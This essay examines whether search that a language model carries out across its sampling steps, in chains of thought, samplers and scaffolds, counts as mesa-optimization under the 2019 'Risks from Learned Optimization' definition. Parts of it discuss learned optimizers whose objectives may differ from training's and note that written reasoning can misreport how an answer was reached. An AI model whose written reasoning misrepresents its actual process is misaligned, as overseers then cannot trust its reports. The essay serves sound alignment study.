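# Search carried out across a language model's sampling steps, and whether it counts as internal optimization

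## How a language model generates text, and what the 2019 definition of an optimizer requires

Externalized search is search that a language model carries out in the text it writes. When a user asks for a travel plan, for instance, the model may write down two routes, describe the problems with each, and then choose one, all in text that anyone can read. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend, ask whether such search counts as optimization inside the system. The question goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, which defines an optimizer as a system that searches "internally". A language model writes one small piece of text at a time, using all the text so far as input for each new piece, which makes it hard to say whether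 search in that text is internal.

### From context to token

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Today's large models are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and they don't change while people use the model. A forward pass is one run of the network, from input text to next-token probabilities. The context is the text the network reads in that pass, including anything it has already written.

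A forward pass gives each possible next token a probability, and code outside the network, called the sampler, chooses one. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the phrase "So long and thanks for". In the first pass the network gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08 (with the vocabulary cut to four words for teaching purposes). The sampler picks "all" and the program adds it to the context. The second pass starts from "So long and thanks for all" and gives "the" 0.77, "your" 0.17, "our" 0.04 and "of" 0.02. The sampler picks "the", the program adds it to the context, and the process repeats until the text ends. If the sampler had drawn "your" in the first step, as it would about one time in seven, the second pass would have started from a different text and the rest of the output could have been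 different.

The sampler is a simple device. The network's raw output is a score $u_i$ for each token, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(w_i) = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

The number $\tau$ is the temperature, which the operator sets. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the four scores are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. A temperature of 1 gives the probabilities above. The probability of "all" rises to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5, and to 0.95 at 0.1. Near zero, the sampler effectively always picks the top token, so the same context always leads to the same text.

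Network, sampler and context, run together step after step, make up what the following sections call the loop, and one complete text that the loop produces is a rollout. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as a single line:

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k)$$

Here $S_0$ is the user's input, $S_k$ is the text after $k$ steps, $\oplus$ means "append", and $\mathcal{M}$ is the model's choice of one token. Their $\mathcal{M}$ covers both the network and the sampler, since they treat the sampler's random seed as part of the call.

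In this description, only $S_k$ passes from one step to the next. The network's activations, the numbers it computes while producing its output, last for a single pass. In practice, programs save time by keeping some of them in a "key-value cache", but Levy and colleagues point out that the network could recompute everything in the cache from the tokens. They compare the arrangement to a person working on a problem at a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can read the board and add one word before each reset. The person could still solve a long problem, but only by writing useful things on the board.

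### Characters

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes two steps that turn a bare language model into a conversational partner. A program alternates the user's text with the model's, and it begins the text with a prompt that typically describes a speaker and gives a few sample exchanges. The most likely continuation is whatever that speaker would write next, so the chatbot's output reads like the speech of one particular person. The speaker is a character, like a character in a play. A prompt can set up a character without changing the weights, because it changes only the context and, through the context, the activations.

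Companies also train their models toward a particular character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses "the Assistant" for the character whose replies the model predicts and "AI assistant" for the whole deployed system. Marks, Lindsey and Olah propose that the network learns to imitate many characters during pretraining and that later training refines the Assistant, though they are unsure how complete this account is.

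A character comes into being only when the loop runs, and Shanahan and colleagues illustrate a consequence of this with a game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, and eventually gives up. The chatbot then names an object that fits all its earlier answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well, so the context had not fixed any one object. The test does not rule out that the network computed something about likely objects in each pass. In a footnote, they remedy the problem by having the model write the object down early in a monologue hidden from the user, so that the context specifies the object from then on.

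### The definition, clause by clause

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a system is optimized to do from what, if anything, it optimizes for. Training optimizes an image classifier to make few errors, but the classifier generally does not optimize for anything itself. They define an optimizer as a system that is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system".

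The definition first requires a search. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger described this as looking over a large set of things and selecting among them by some criterion. A "tabular" model, which learns the output for every input separately, has nothing to select among, so the 2019 paper rules it out. The search can be over possible outputs, policies, plans, strategies "or similar", and the wording doesn't restrict the form these options take. For example, a training algorithm searches over settings of the weights, and a route planner searches over routes.

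The system must also compare the options by a score and look for ones that score high, though the definition does not require it to find the best. Hubinger and colleagues still call a system an optimizer when its search is defective because of unsound reasoning or too little computing power.

The definition requires the system to explicitly represent the objective that its mechanism uses to compare options. It is not enough that an observer can fit an objective to the system from outside, because an observer can fit an objective to any system. The paper calls this kind of objective a "behavioral objective". Even a brick perfectly maximizes a function that gives 1 if the brick does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise, but knowing this is not useful.

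The last term to explain is "internally", which Hubinger and colleagues contrast with input-output behaviour but do not otherwise define. In their glossary, they apply it to both the search and the objective ("internally-represented") and omit the word "explicitly", which they use in the main text. They do not say how to determine the boundary of a system made of several parts.

### Internal structure and the bottle cap

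"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) states that whether a system is an optimizer is "a property of its internal structure", meaning the algorithm it physically implements, and not of its input-output behaviour. The paper's example is a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in a bottle but runs no optimization algorithm. The search happened earlier, when a person considered possible ways of closing a bottle and chose this one.

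The bottle cap example comes from Daniel Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, which credits it to Abram Demski. Filan argues against a family of definitions on which a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be without the system. Under these definitions, a bottle cap counts as an optimizer, and Filan's liver counts as an optimizer of his bank balance, since without it he would not be alive to earn anything. Filan thinks the liver is the stronger case. Someone who prefers to define optimizers by behaviour can answer that a cap is easier to describe as a rigid object than as an optimizer, but there is no comparably easy description of a liver. A reader of the post replied that a real optimizer would keep the water in under far more circumstances than a cap does, including hostile ones. That is a sensible test, but it is still based on behaviour.

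Filan, who also hosts AXRP, asked Hubinger why the definition depends on a system's internal structure. Filan argued that a behavioural definition might be easier to work with, because training selects networks by what they do and researchers know little about their internals. Hubinger agreed that training selects on behaviour, but said that behaviour during training can't distinguish the cases that matter. A network that searches for high scorers and one that follows rules of thumb may act identically on the training data and then behave differently in a new situation. This is a good reason to care about a system's internals, but it doesn't provide a way to recognize an optimizer by examining them.

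Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no general and precise definition" of the term, which, together with the difficulty of interpreting neural networks, makes it hard to tell whether a given model is an optimizer. In a footnote they add that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for what ultimately worries them, a system that pushes toward some coherent but unsafe objective. Filan, reviewing his own post later, knew of no definition that would let someone examine a system's workings and decide whether it is an optimizer. The 2019 wording is therefore best treated as a working definition that leaves much to judgement, and it is easy to find cases it does not settle. For example, a sampler at near-zero temperature goes through the whole vocabulary and takes the token with the highest probability, which, read literally, the definition would perhaps count as a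 search through possible outputs for one that scores high.

### Optimizer and learned optimizer

The paper is mainly about optimizers that nobody wrote. Training is itself an optimizer, because it searches through possible weights for ones that do well on a measure the programmers chose. Hubinger and colleagues call training the base optimizer and its measure the base objective. If the learned algorithm that training finds is also an optimizer, they call it a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" was coined as the opposite of "meta") and its objective the mesa-objective. The two objectives can differ because training selects algorithms only by their results. They compare this to evolution, though they don't expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny. Evolution selected organisms for passing on their genes, but it produced human brains, which plan and choose for purposes of their own, sometimes including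 having no children.

The base optimizer trains a language model in several stages. Jurafsky and Martin list four: predicting the next token in a huge body of text, following instructions, matching people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) on problems with checkable answers. The measure of success changes between stages, so there is no single base objective.

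Whether the loop is an optimizer and whether it is a learned optimizer are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse. A mesa-optimizer is a learned optimizer, so a loop that isn't an optimizer can't be a mesa-optimizer, but a loop that is an optimizer may not be a learned one. The paper's own examples show the difference.

| System | Optimizer? | Mesa-optimizer? |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No |
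| Image classifier | In general, no | No, although training produced it |
| Training algorithm | Yes, over weights | No; programmers wrote it |
| TreeQN | Yes, over plans | No; programmers built the search in |
| Human brain | Yes | Yes, with evolution as base optimizer |

TreeQN is a reinforcement-learning agent that runs a tree search, a branching look-ahead over possible futures, as part of its network's own computation. Although the search is entirely internal, Hubinger and colleagues call the agent an optimizer "by design", which shows that a search can run inside a network without training having produced it. They add that training might in principle discover a similar algorithm unaided.

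Only part of a language model's sampling loop comes from training. Training produced the weights, but programmers wrote the sampler and the instruction to append each token. The user may also have contributed by asking the model to write three plans and choose one. Someone could therefore accept that the loop searches but deny that training made it search.

### The same tokens, twice

Suppose a user asks how to reach a city before noon, and the character writes that the train arrives at 11:20 and the bus at 12:40, so the bus is too late and the user should take the train. The character has compared two options against a criterion and selected one, assuming that the written comparison actually determined the choice, which is an empirical matter. The network produced each token of that passage in a completed forward pass, and the token then became input to the next pass. When the whole sampling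 loop is treated as the system, those tokens are intermediate states, like the values a program holds in memory while it runs.

Levy and colleagues give an example that doesn't involve language. It uses the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each term depends on all those before it. A function receives the terms so far and returns the next one. Given 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, it computes 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 and returns 42. The earlier numbers are external input to the function, but they are working memory for the process that builds the sequence by calling the function repeatedly.

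The arithmetic is the same whether the system is taken to be the network or the whole sampling loop, but how the 2019 definition applies depends on that choice. The requirement to arrive before noon is in the context, which is part of the loop but an input to the network at every pass. The choice also changes what counts as internal structure and what counts as behaviour. Writing out two routes, for example, is input-output behaviour of the network but part of the loop's internal workings. The bottle cap example doesn't help with this choice, because it is clear where a bottle cap ends.

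## How a search can run across sampling steps

In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers, using each exactly once, by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24. The puzzle is small enough that a reader can follow a whole search through the loop. Suppose the numbers are 4, 7, 8 and 8, and a character writes this:

> 4+7+8+8 = 27, no. 8×4−8 = 24, but no 7, so no. 8×7−8×4 = 24, all used. Answer: 8×7−8×4.

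### The example, token by token

For simplicity, this example treats every number, sign and word as one token. The context starts as the prompt, which contains the rules, the four numbers and the target. In the first forward pass, the network spreads probability over several reasonable tokens, such as any of the numbers or an opening bracket. The sampler draws "4" and the program appends it to the context. The next pass takes the prompt and the "4" as input and gives most of the probability to the arithmetic signs. The sampler draws "+". Five more rounds complete the first candidate, "4+7+8+8".

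The network then evaluates the candidate. If it adds correctly, it puts nearly all the probability after the equals sign on "27", so the sampler's draw hardly matters. The next pass has both the 27 and the target in its input, and it makes "no" likely. The sampler draws "no", which is the decision to reject the candidate. The context now contains the candidate, its value and its rejection, and later passes that read all three will tend to give the same sum a lower probability.

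The next candidate, 8×4−8, does make 24, so rejecting it takes a second check. The passes after "= 24" compare the candidate's numbers with those in the prompt. The words "but no 7" put the result into the context, and the decision, "so no", follows. The network probably gave some probability to "Answer" straight after "= 24". If the sampler had drawn that token, the rollout could have ended with an invalid answer, because the sampler doesn't check the arithmetic or the rules.

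The context now contains two failed attempts and the reason each failed. The passes that produce 8×7−8×4 can reuse the product 8×4 and include the missing 7. The network then writes the evaluation "= 24, all used" and the decision "Answer", after which it only has to copy the expression.

| Candidate | Evaluation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 4+7+8+8 | = 27 | no |
| 8×4−8 | = 24, but no 7 | so no |
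| 8×7−8×4 | = 24, all used | Answer |

The loop produces each of these tokens in the same way, by running a forward pass, sampling a token and adding it to the context. The sampler never uses the target of 24, so any comparison with the target happens in the forward passes.

### The loop as a formula

The formula of Levy and colleagues treats the network and the sampler as one step. Separating them gives

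$$x_{t+1} \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid c_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = c_t \oplus x_{t+1}$$

Here $c_t$ is the context after $t$ tokens, $p_\theta$ is the network with fixed weights $\theta$, and $\sim$ means the sampler draws $x_{t+1}$ from the network's distribution. The context is the state of the process because, given those weights and the sampler's settings, it determines the probability of every possible continuation.

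A state in this sense need not describe the search accurately. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the written trace from the underlying state of the problem, and warns that the trace can show parts of a process without reporting it faithfully.

Multiplying the probabilities of the individual tokens gives the probability of a whole rollout:

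$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T \mid c_0) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_t \mid c_{t-1})$$

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) starts from this identity, which means that sampling one token at a time at temperature 1 is equivalent to drawing a complete text from the model's distribution over texts. A text that ends in a wrong answer therefore comes up with exactly the probability the model assigns it. Any preference for texts that end well must come from the network's token probabilities or from some other code.

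### How information gets from the last layer to the first

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. At each position in the text, the first layer starts from the token at that position, and each layer passes its result up to the next. A mechanism called attention also lets a layer use what the layer below it computed at earlier positions. Information can therefore move up through the layers and forward through the text, but not down to a lower layer.

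Suppose a network has 40 layers, and layer 20 works out, at the position of "27", that the sum has missed the target. Unless the model writes that result down, only layers 21 to 40 can use it at later positions. The output of layer 40 is used only to compute the probabilities for the next token. The sampler picks one token from those probabilities, and that token enters layer 1 at the next position. In a standard transformer this is the only path from the last layer back to the first, and it lets the network start a fresh computation from a conclusion it has already reached. How much searching a network can do without this path is a separate question.

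A token sampled from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information to the next pass, while the activations at a single position consist of thousands of numbers. If the sampler draws "no", the next pass receives the same token whether the network gave it a probability of 0.95 or 0.4.

A few tokens can redirect a whole text. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. On 120 problems from the AIME, a US school mathematics competition, the base model got 10.0% of its attempts right and the trained version 19.3%. When the researchers forced the base model to begin with the word "Alright", as the trained version does, its score rose to 13.2%. They then ran both models on the same text and used the trained model's top choice of token wherever the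 two models' top choices differed. This replaced about 4% of the base model's tokens, raised its score to 18.4%, and increased the average response from 3,248 tokens to 6,217. Only tokens passed between the two models, so tokens were enough to transmit most of the benefit.

### Selecting in a chain of thought

The character in the example selects among candidates within a single chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The same network generates the candidates, the evaluations and the decision to stop, and the ordinary sampler draws every token. Reinforcement learning can strengthen this behavior, but a prompt can also produce it.

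A chain of thought can run without any search. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu et al., 2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard Game of 24 puzzles, prompting it to write three equations leading to an answer, with one attempt per puzzle. It solved 4%. About 60% of the chains had already failed at the first equation, often within the first three tokens, because the remaining numbers could no longer make 24. Those chains followed a single candidate without comparing it to others. Because sampling only adds text, a model can backtrack only by writing that it is doing so, and the abandoned attempt stays in the context.

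### Selecting in the sampler

A more elaborate sampler can do the selecting instead. In beam search, code keeps a fixed number of partial texts, extends each with several possible next tokens, and retains the extensions with the highest total probability. In best-of-n sampling, the loop produces n complete texts from the same prompt, and code scores them and returns the best. In the Game of 24, the scorer could be a few lines of code that check the arithmetic. Unlike the three attempts in the chain of thought, these n attempts can't build on one another, because each has its own context.

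Karan and Du built a sampler to draw each text $x$ with probability proportional to $p(x)^\alpha$, which favours texts that the model gives a high probability as a whole. They used $\alpha = 4$ in most of their experiments. This differs from lowering the temperature, as they show with two-token texts where "ab" has probability 0.40, "ba" and "bb" have 0.25 each, and "aa" has 0. (These add up to 0.9, but only the ratios matter.) With $\alpha = 2$, the weight for starting with "a" is 0.40² = 0.16 and the weight for "b" is 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125, so the sampler is more likely to start with "a", which leads to the likeliest text. Low-temperature sampling sharpens each token choice without taking account of how probability is spread over the possible continuations. It squares the sum, giving "b" a weight of (0.25 + 0.25)² = 0.25 against 0.16 for "a", so it is more likely to start with "b".

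Nobody can compute the full distribution over long texts, so Karan and Du approximate it with a standard method, Metropolis–Hastings. The program adds 192 tokens at a time. After each addition it picks a random position in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything from there on, and replaces the old version $x$ with the new version $x'$ with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(x')^\alpha}{p(x)^\alpha}\cdot\frac{q(x \mid x')}{q(x' \mid x)}\right\}$$

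The second fraction corrects for how easily the rewriting step, $q$, produces each version. The program repeats this ten times before moving on. It tends to keep likelier texts but sometimes accepts a less likely one, which helps it avoid getting stuck. The score is the model's own probability, and the procedure never checks whether the answer is right. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 69.0% for low-temperature sampling and 78.5% for reinforcement learning. It used nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

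Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a paper also called *Reasoning with Sampling*, changed where the program cuts the text. A random cut usually falls in the middle of routine working and rarely lets the program revise an early choice, such as the method of proof. Their program cuts more often where the network's uncertainty about the next token has just jumped. To test whether these positions matter, they rewrote texts 16 times from each of several cuts. After cuts at large jumps, 63% of the final answers were distinct, compared with 47% after cuts at small ones. They also tested five models on four benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, ordinary sampling scored 35.9%, low-temperature sampling 62.3%, random cuts 67.4% and their method 71.9%. Finally, they compared their sampler with best-of-n, which used a matching number of tokens and picked the text with the highest average log-probability.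 Their sampler beat ordinary best-of-n in all six comparisons and low-temperature best-of-n in five.

Most of the reported gain comes from a weak baseline. Zhou and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both ran the random-cut sampler with Qwen3-8B-Base on MATH500 and got similar scores, 79.5% and 78.5%. Zhou and colleagues compare this with 58.5% for ordinary sampling, but Zhang and colleagues got 76.0% just by sampling at a temperature of 0.6. The random-cut sampler's advantage over sampling at that temperature is thus two or three points. On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, Zhang and colleagues found no consistent gain, though Zhou and colleagues did find one on the 2026 problems. Selecting whole texts by their probability seems to help modestly, and less reliably on hard problems.

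Some samplers extend several candidate texts at once. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes one that weights partial texts, drops some and duplicates others. To duplicate a text, the selection code must also copy its cached activations, so it handles part of the network's working state as well as the text.

### Selecting in a scaffold

A scaffold is a program that calls the model repeatedly, stores the results and selects its next input. Yao and colleagues built an early one for the Game of 24. Their code prompted GPT-4 to propose possible next equations, then to judge three times whether each resulting set of numbers could still reach 24, answering "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". It kept the five best partial solutions and repeated the process until it had three equations. This solved 74% of the games. Sampling 100 ordinary chains of thought per game solved 49%, even when a game counted as solved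 if any one of the chains was right.

In this arrangement, the network proposes and evaluates alternatives, while ordinary code stores them and discards the rejected ones. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call such code a harness in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, and say it is debatable whether the model or the harness does the "self-reflecting".

In optimization by prompting, the scaffold puts earlier solutions and their scores in the prompt and asks the network for better ones. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, asked for up to eight at each step. When the prompt showed scores improving from (8, 7) to (8, 6) to (8, 5), GPT-4 was the model most likely to try (8, 4) next. So the network was using the scores to choose a direction, in addition to the ranking done by the code. The method always found the shortest route through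 10 cities. With 50 cities, GPT-4's routes were on average 11% longer than the shortest route, slightly worse than those from a simple hand-written rule.

Evolutionary program search applies the same idea to code. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, a language model alters some of the better programs in a population, and fixed code runs and scores each new program (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). A similar system, *ThetaEvolve* (2025), ranks the programs in its database and deletes some when the database is full. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out that AlphaEvolve's whole discovery process takes place while the model is in use, without training on the target problem.

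Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested how much elaborate selection contributes. They took nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve work and gave each method a budget of $20 per problem, using Gemini 2.5 models throughout. Independent sampling, which is best-of-n applied to programs, matched or beat the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine. A method that showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run without error matched or beat it on six. They ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so these counts are rough. On one problem, all the methods improved a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all reached 0.3482 after the researchers reformulated the problem. The researchers' choice of search space mattered more there than the choice of search method.

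Elaborate selection sometimes reduces the number of evaluations a search needs. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that, in tests of its system's components, a plain evolutionary version needed more than twice as many evaluations as the full system to match it on packing 26 circles into a square.

In some agent systems of 2026, the loop also produces the scoring rule. In *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) had four language-model agents design solvers for a hard class of logic puzzles. One set strategy, one wrote scoring functions, one planned and one wrote solvers. Code combined the rankings from the different scoring functions, giving more weight to those that agreed with the rest. The search produced 414 solvers and 42 scoring functions. On new puzzles with 2,560 variables, its leading solver needed a median of about 655,000 steps, more than 38 times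 fewer than a tuned baseline, which had not solved half of them after 25 million. With a single fixed scoring function from an expert, the search did even better in one run and much worse in another. In a system like this, the objective is code that a network wrote, stored in the scaffold's files and applied by other code.

### Counting the selection in bits

Bits measure how strongly a search selects. Each halving of the options counts as one bit, so picking one option in 16 takes 4 bits. Best-of-15 sampling comes to about the same. To see why, imagine drawing a sixteenth sample. All 16 come from the same distribution, so each has a 1 in 16 chance of being the best, ignoring ties. The new sample therefore beats the best of the first 15 one time in 16, which means that the winner lies, on average, at the edge of the top sixteenth of what the model produces. For n samples:

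$$\text{bits} \approx \log_2(n+1)$$

The selecting code applies all 4 of these bits, since the network would have produced the same 15 texts without any scoring. Each further bit roughly doubles the number of samples needed, so 5 bits take 31 samples and 10 bits take 1,023. Selecting in stages can require less sampling. A scaffold that keeps 5 of 40 partial solutions applies 3 bits, and three such rounds apply 9 bits with 120 short candidates, where best-of-n would need 511 complete texts. This works only if the scores for partial solutions predict which ones can be finished.

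The count is relative to what the model already tends to write. *Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023) estimates that any four numbers allow nearly 13,000 distinct expressions, so picking out one takes between 13 and 14 bits (fewer if several make 24). Choosing the best of three random expressions would provide only 2 bits. A character that succeeds on its third try therefore does so mostly because the network already makes promising expressions likely.

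The formula doesn't apply to a chain of thought, because each attempt depends on the ones before it. But we can still compare the first proposal with the final answer. If a model's first proposal were right one time in 16 and its final answer were nearly always right, the loop would have added about 4 bits without any code outside the network selecting among the attempts.

### Taking parts away

Setting the temperature near zero removes the sampler's randomness. The model still searches in its chain of thought, but it writes the same candidates every time. This doesn't necessarily make its answers worse. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 71.8% on MATH500 when it always took the top token and 71.1% with random draws. Best-of-15 produces 15 copies of one text, so choosing among them applies no bits of selection. Beam search is unaffected because it doesn't use random draws.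 A scaffold can keep searching if its prompts change or ask for several different options, but it will get the same answer if it repeats a prompt.

Removing the stored text also requires deleting the cached activations, since later passes can read those too. The character working on 4, 7, 8 and 8 would then have only the prompt at every step, and no search could extend beyond a single pass. Best-of-n never shares text between attempts, but each attempt needs its own context while it is being written, and the code needs the finished texts to choose the best one. A scaffold that loses only its record of earlier candidates becomes something like the independent sampling that Gideoni and colleagues tested, which was still competitive on four of nine problems because code kept the best program.

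A search within a chain of thought doesn't depend on an external scaffold, whereas best-of-n without its selecting code is just one ordinary rollout. In a 2023 comparison, GPT-4 solved 74% of Game of 24 puzzles with a scaffold and 4% without one, though the scaffold also let it generate far more text. Today's reasoning models, which reinforcement learning has trained to write long chains of thought, can propose and reject many candidates in one rollout, so they may lose much less without a scaffold.

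| Where the selecting happens | Without randomness | Without stored text | Without outer selecting code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Search continues, the same each time | No search beyond a single pass | Nothing changes |
| Sampler (best-of-n) | Identical candidates, 0 bits | No complete candidates to compare | One ordinary rollout |
| Scaffold | Less variety; may stall | No building on earlier candidates | Only the search within each rollout |

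## The view that only search inside the trained network counts

On one reading of the 2019 definition, only the trained network can be a mesa-optimizer, and only if it searches within its own computation. A model that solves a Game of 24 puzzle by writing down expressions and rejecting them would not qualify on that evidence alone. It would have to compare options in its activations during a forward pass. People who hold this view can accept that the sampling loop searches, and even that the loop is an optimizer, but they deny that this makes the network an optimizer or that the loop's search is the kind of learned optimization the paper was about.

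### The network as the unit

The paper's wording supports this reading. Hubinger and colleagues describe a mesa-optimizer in deep learning as "simply a neural network" that carries out some kind of optimization, as opposed to an "emergent subagent" hidden within the network. They were warning against looking for an optimizer in some part of the network, but they also treated the network, rather than a larger program built around it, as the thing to classify. Hubinger described the paper similarly on the AXRP podcast, saying it was about what happens when training produces a model and "that model is itself doing optimization".

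Two other passages put the boundary in the same place. Hubinger and colleagues write that the learned algorithm "directly takes actions based on its input", which leaves the input and the actions (for a language model, the context and the next token) outside the algorithm. Hubinger and colleagues also write that a mesa-optimizer's objective depends entirely on its internal workings, but in the example of the train and the bus, a different message from the user would have given the same network a different requirement. None of these passages was written with a chain of thought in mind, so they show how the term was used but don't settle whether it applies to this case.

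Hubinger later confirmed that he meant "mesa-optimizer" narrowly. In a forum exchange that appears in *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*, Vladimir Mikulik, one of the paper's authors, asked him whether he meant the paper's sense or a looser one, as when people call a human an optimizer. Hubinger answered that he meant something "mechanistically implementing search". He was not sure that humans fit, and thought they were probably a non-central case. He would probably not count a "bag of heuristics", a collection of rules of thumb, unless the heuristics were guiding a planning process.

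Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, draws a similar line for OpenAI's o-series, an early family of reasoning models. He sees "a world of difference" between a system that gets better results by thinking longer and a mesa-optimizer "in the strong sense", which has an explicitly represented goal that someone could replace to redirect its search. He seriously doubts that the first transformative AI systems will be mesa-optimizers in this sense. Shah grants that anyone can redirect a chatbot by changing its prompt, but if that stayed true all the way to superintelligence, he would conclude that alignment had turned out not to be a problem. This gives the view a practical motive, because the goals to worry about are those that a new prompt would not replace, and the natural place to look for them is inside the network.

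### AlphaZero and hard-coded search

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, is a good example of a search that runs partly outside a network. Given a position, its network returns a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Hand-written code then runs a Monte Carlo tree search. It follows promising moves to new positions, evaluates them with the network, and uses the results to decide which lines to explore further and which move to play.

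*Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of the 2019 paper's second section, describes such programs as explicitly built optimizers that combine hard-coded search with learned heuristics. It also suggests that building in a search might make mesa-optimization less likely, because doing a task well takes some minimum amount of optimization, measurable in bits. Training can supply some of it in advance by tuning the network, and the network can supply some by searching when it runs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a game needs 20 bits per position and tuned heuristics supply 12. The network must then supply the other 8 by searching, unless a hard-coded tree search does. If the tree search supplies them, there is less pressure for training to produce a network that searches.

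This suggestion makes sense only if the tree search does not count as mesa-optimization, because otherwise adding it would guarantee what it was meant to prevent.

A commenter under the post had expected a learned objective to be enough, and asked why the search algorithm had to be learned too. Mikulik answered that hard-coding the search gives programmers more access to the objective and more control over it. When training also produces the search, the optimizer is more opaque, and it is hard to tell which weights represent its objective. A search in a chain of thought falls somewhere between these cases. No programmer wrote the search procedure, but if the objective is in the prompt, nobody has to look for it among the weights.

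Another exchange under *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* concerned a network that learns to reason about optimization, perhaps to predict what people will do, and then reuses that machinery to make plans. A commenter objected that this network would be a policy that chooses how to use an optimizer, which sounded more like the subagent picture. One of the paper's authors replied that all of the machinery would be learned and internal, so the network could use it for anything, and that systems with hard-coded optimization "aren't mesa-optimizers". The commenter had already understood that the machinery would be learned, and was objecting that the policy "contains an optimizer rather than being an optimizer", whereas the paper's definition seemed to require the policy to be one.

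The author's reply rules out AlphaZero and any scaffold whose search a programmer wrote. The commenter's point matters for a different case, a network that runs a small search inside a forward pass only to predict a chess player's next move. That network is not a mesa-optimizer if containing an optimizer is not enough, but it may well be one if learned, internal and reusable search is enough, as the author seems to have thought. Under either standard, being part of a larger system that searches does not make a network an optimizer. AlphaZero's network, for example, is not an optimizer just because it supplies a tree search with heuristics, whether or not the whole program counts as one.

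The network itself might still do some search. One commenter was fairly sure that AlphaZero would remain very good without its tree search. One of the post's authors believed it would play at about the level of an International Master, which is strong but not superhuman. This author suspected that the network already did some search internally and would have to do more to match the full program. These were guesses made in 2019, without measurements. The commenter also cited OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which played the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II without AlphaZero's kind of search, as evidence that most of the optimizing can happen during training, but acknowledged that those networks might have contained mesa-optimizers that nobody could detect.

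AlphaZero is a close match for language-model systems in which code selects among candidates, but a poor match for a single chain of thought, where the hand-written code makes no use of the target. In a chain of thought, the tendencies to reject a bad candidate and try another are in the weights, or come from the prompt acting on the weights. People who hold the view therefore need a further argument to exclude a chain of thought.

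### Written tokens as behaviour

One such argument starts from the 2019 paper's rule against judging whether a system is an optimizer by its input-output behaviour. A chain of thought is a record of the network's outputs, often thousands of them, so anyone who concludes from it that the network is an optimizer is judging it by its behaviour.

A thought experiment shows that the text a network produces can't be what makes it an optimizer. Suppose a table replaced the network and listed, for every possible context, the same next-token probabilities that the network would give. Nobody could build this table, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $100{,}000^{30} = 10^{150}$ different contexts of just 30 tokens, but the argument doesn't require building it. With the same sampler and the same random draws, the table would produce the same text, rejecting the same expressions for 4, 7, 8 and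 8 and reaching the same answer. Yet the 2019 paper rules out "tabular" models, such as this table, as mesa-optimizers.

On the view that only search inside the trained network counts, a rejected expression in the context is like a marker dropped by a robot in a maze. The robot may find the exit by driving into dead ends and backing out, leaving a marker at each one so that it doesn't return. The markers guide its later moves, but they lie on the floor of the maze, and few people would call them part of the robot's internal structure.

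The reply, as in the Catalan-number example, is that tokens are outputs of the network but internal states of the loop. This reply is more persuasive for a language model than for the robot, because the program keeps the context for the network to read again. Many products also hide the chain of thought and show the user only the answer, so it is odd to call the hidden text the product's behaviour.

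But the reply makes three assumptions. The first is that the loop is the system the definition applies to, which is the point in dispute. The second is that the model reaches its answer through the text it writes. If the network had already found 8×7−8×4 in its first pass and then wrote two failed attempts before the answer, the transcript would look the same even though the loop had not searched. The third is that text can be internal even though a user or a program can read and edit it between steps. This assumption seems safe, since researchers can read and edit activations too.

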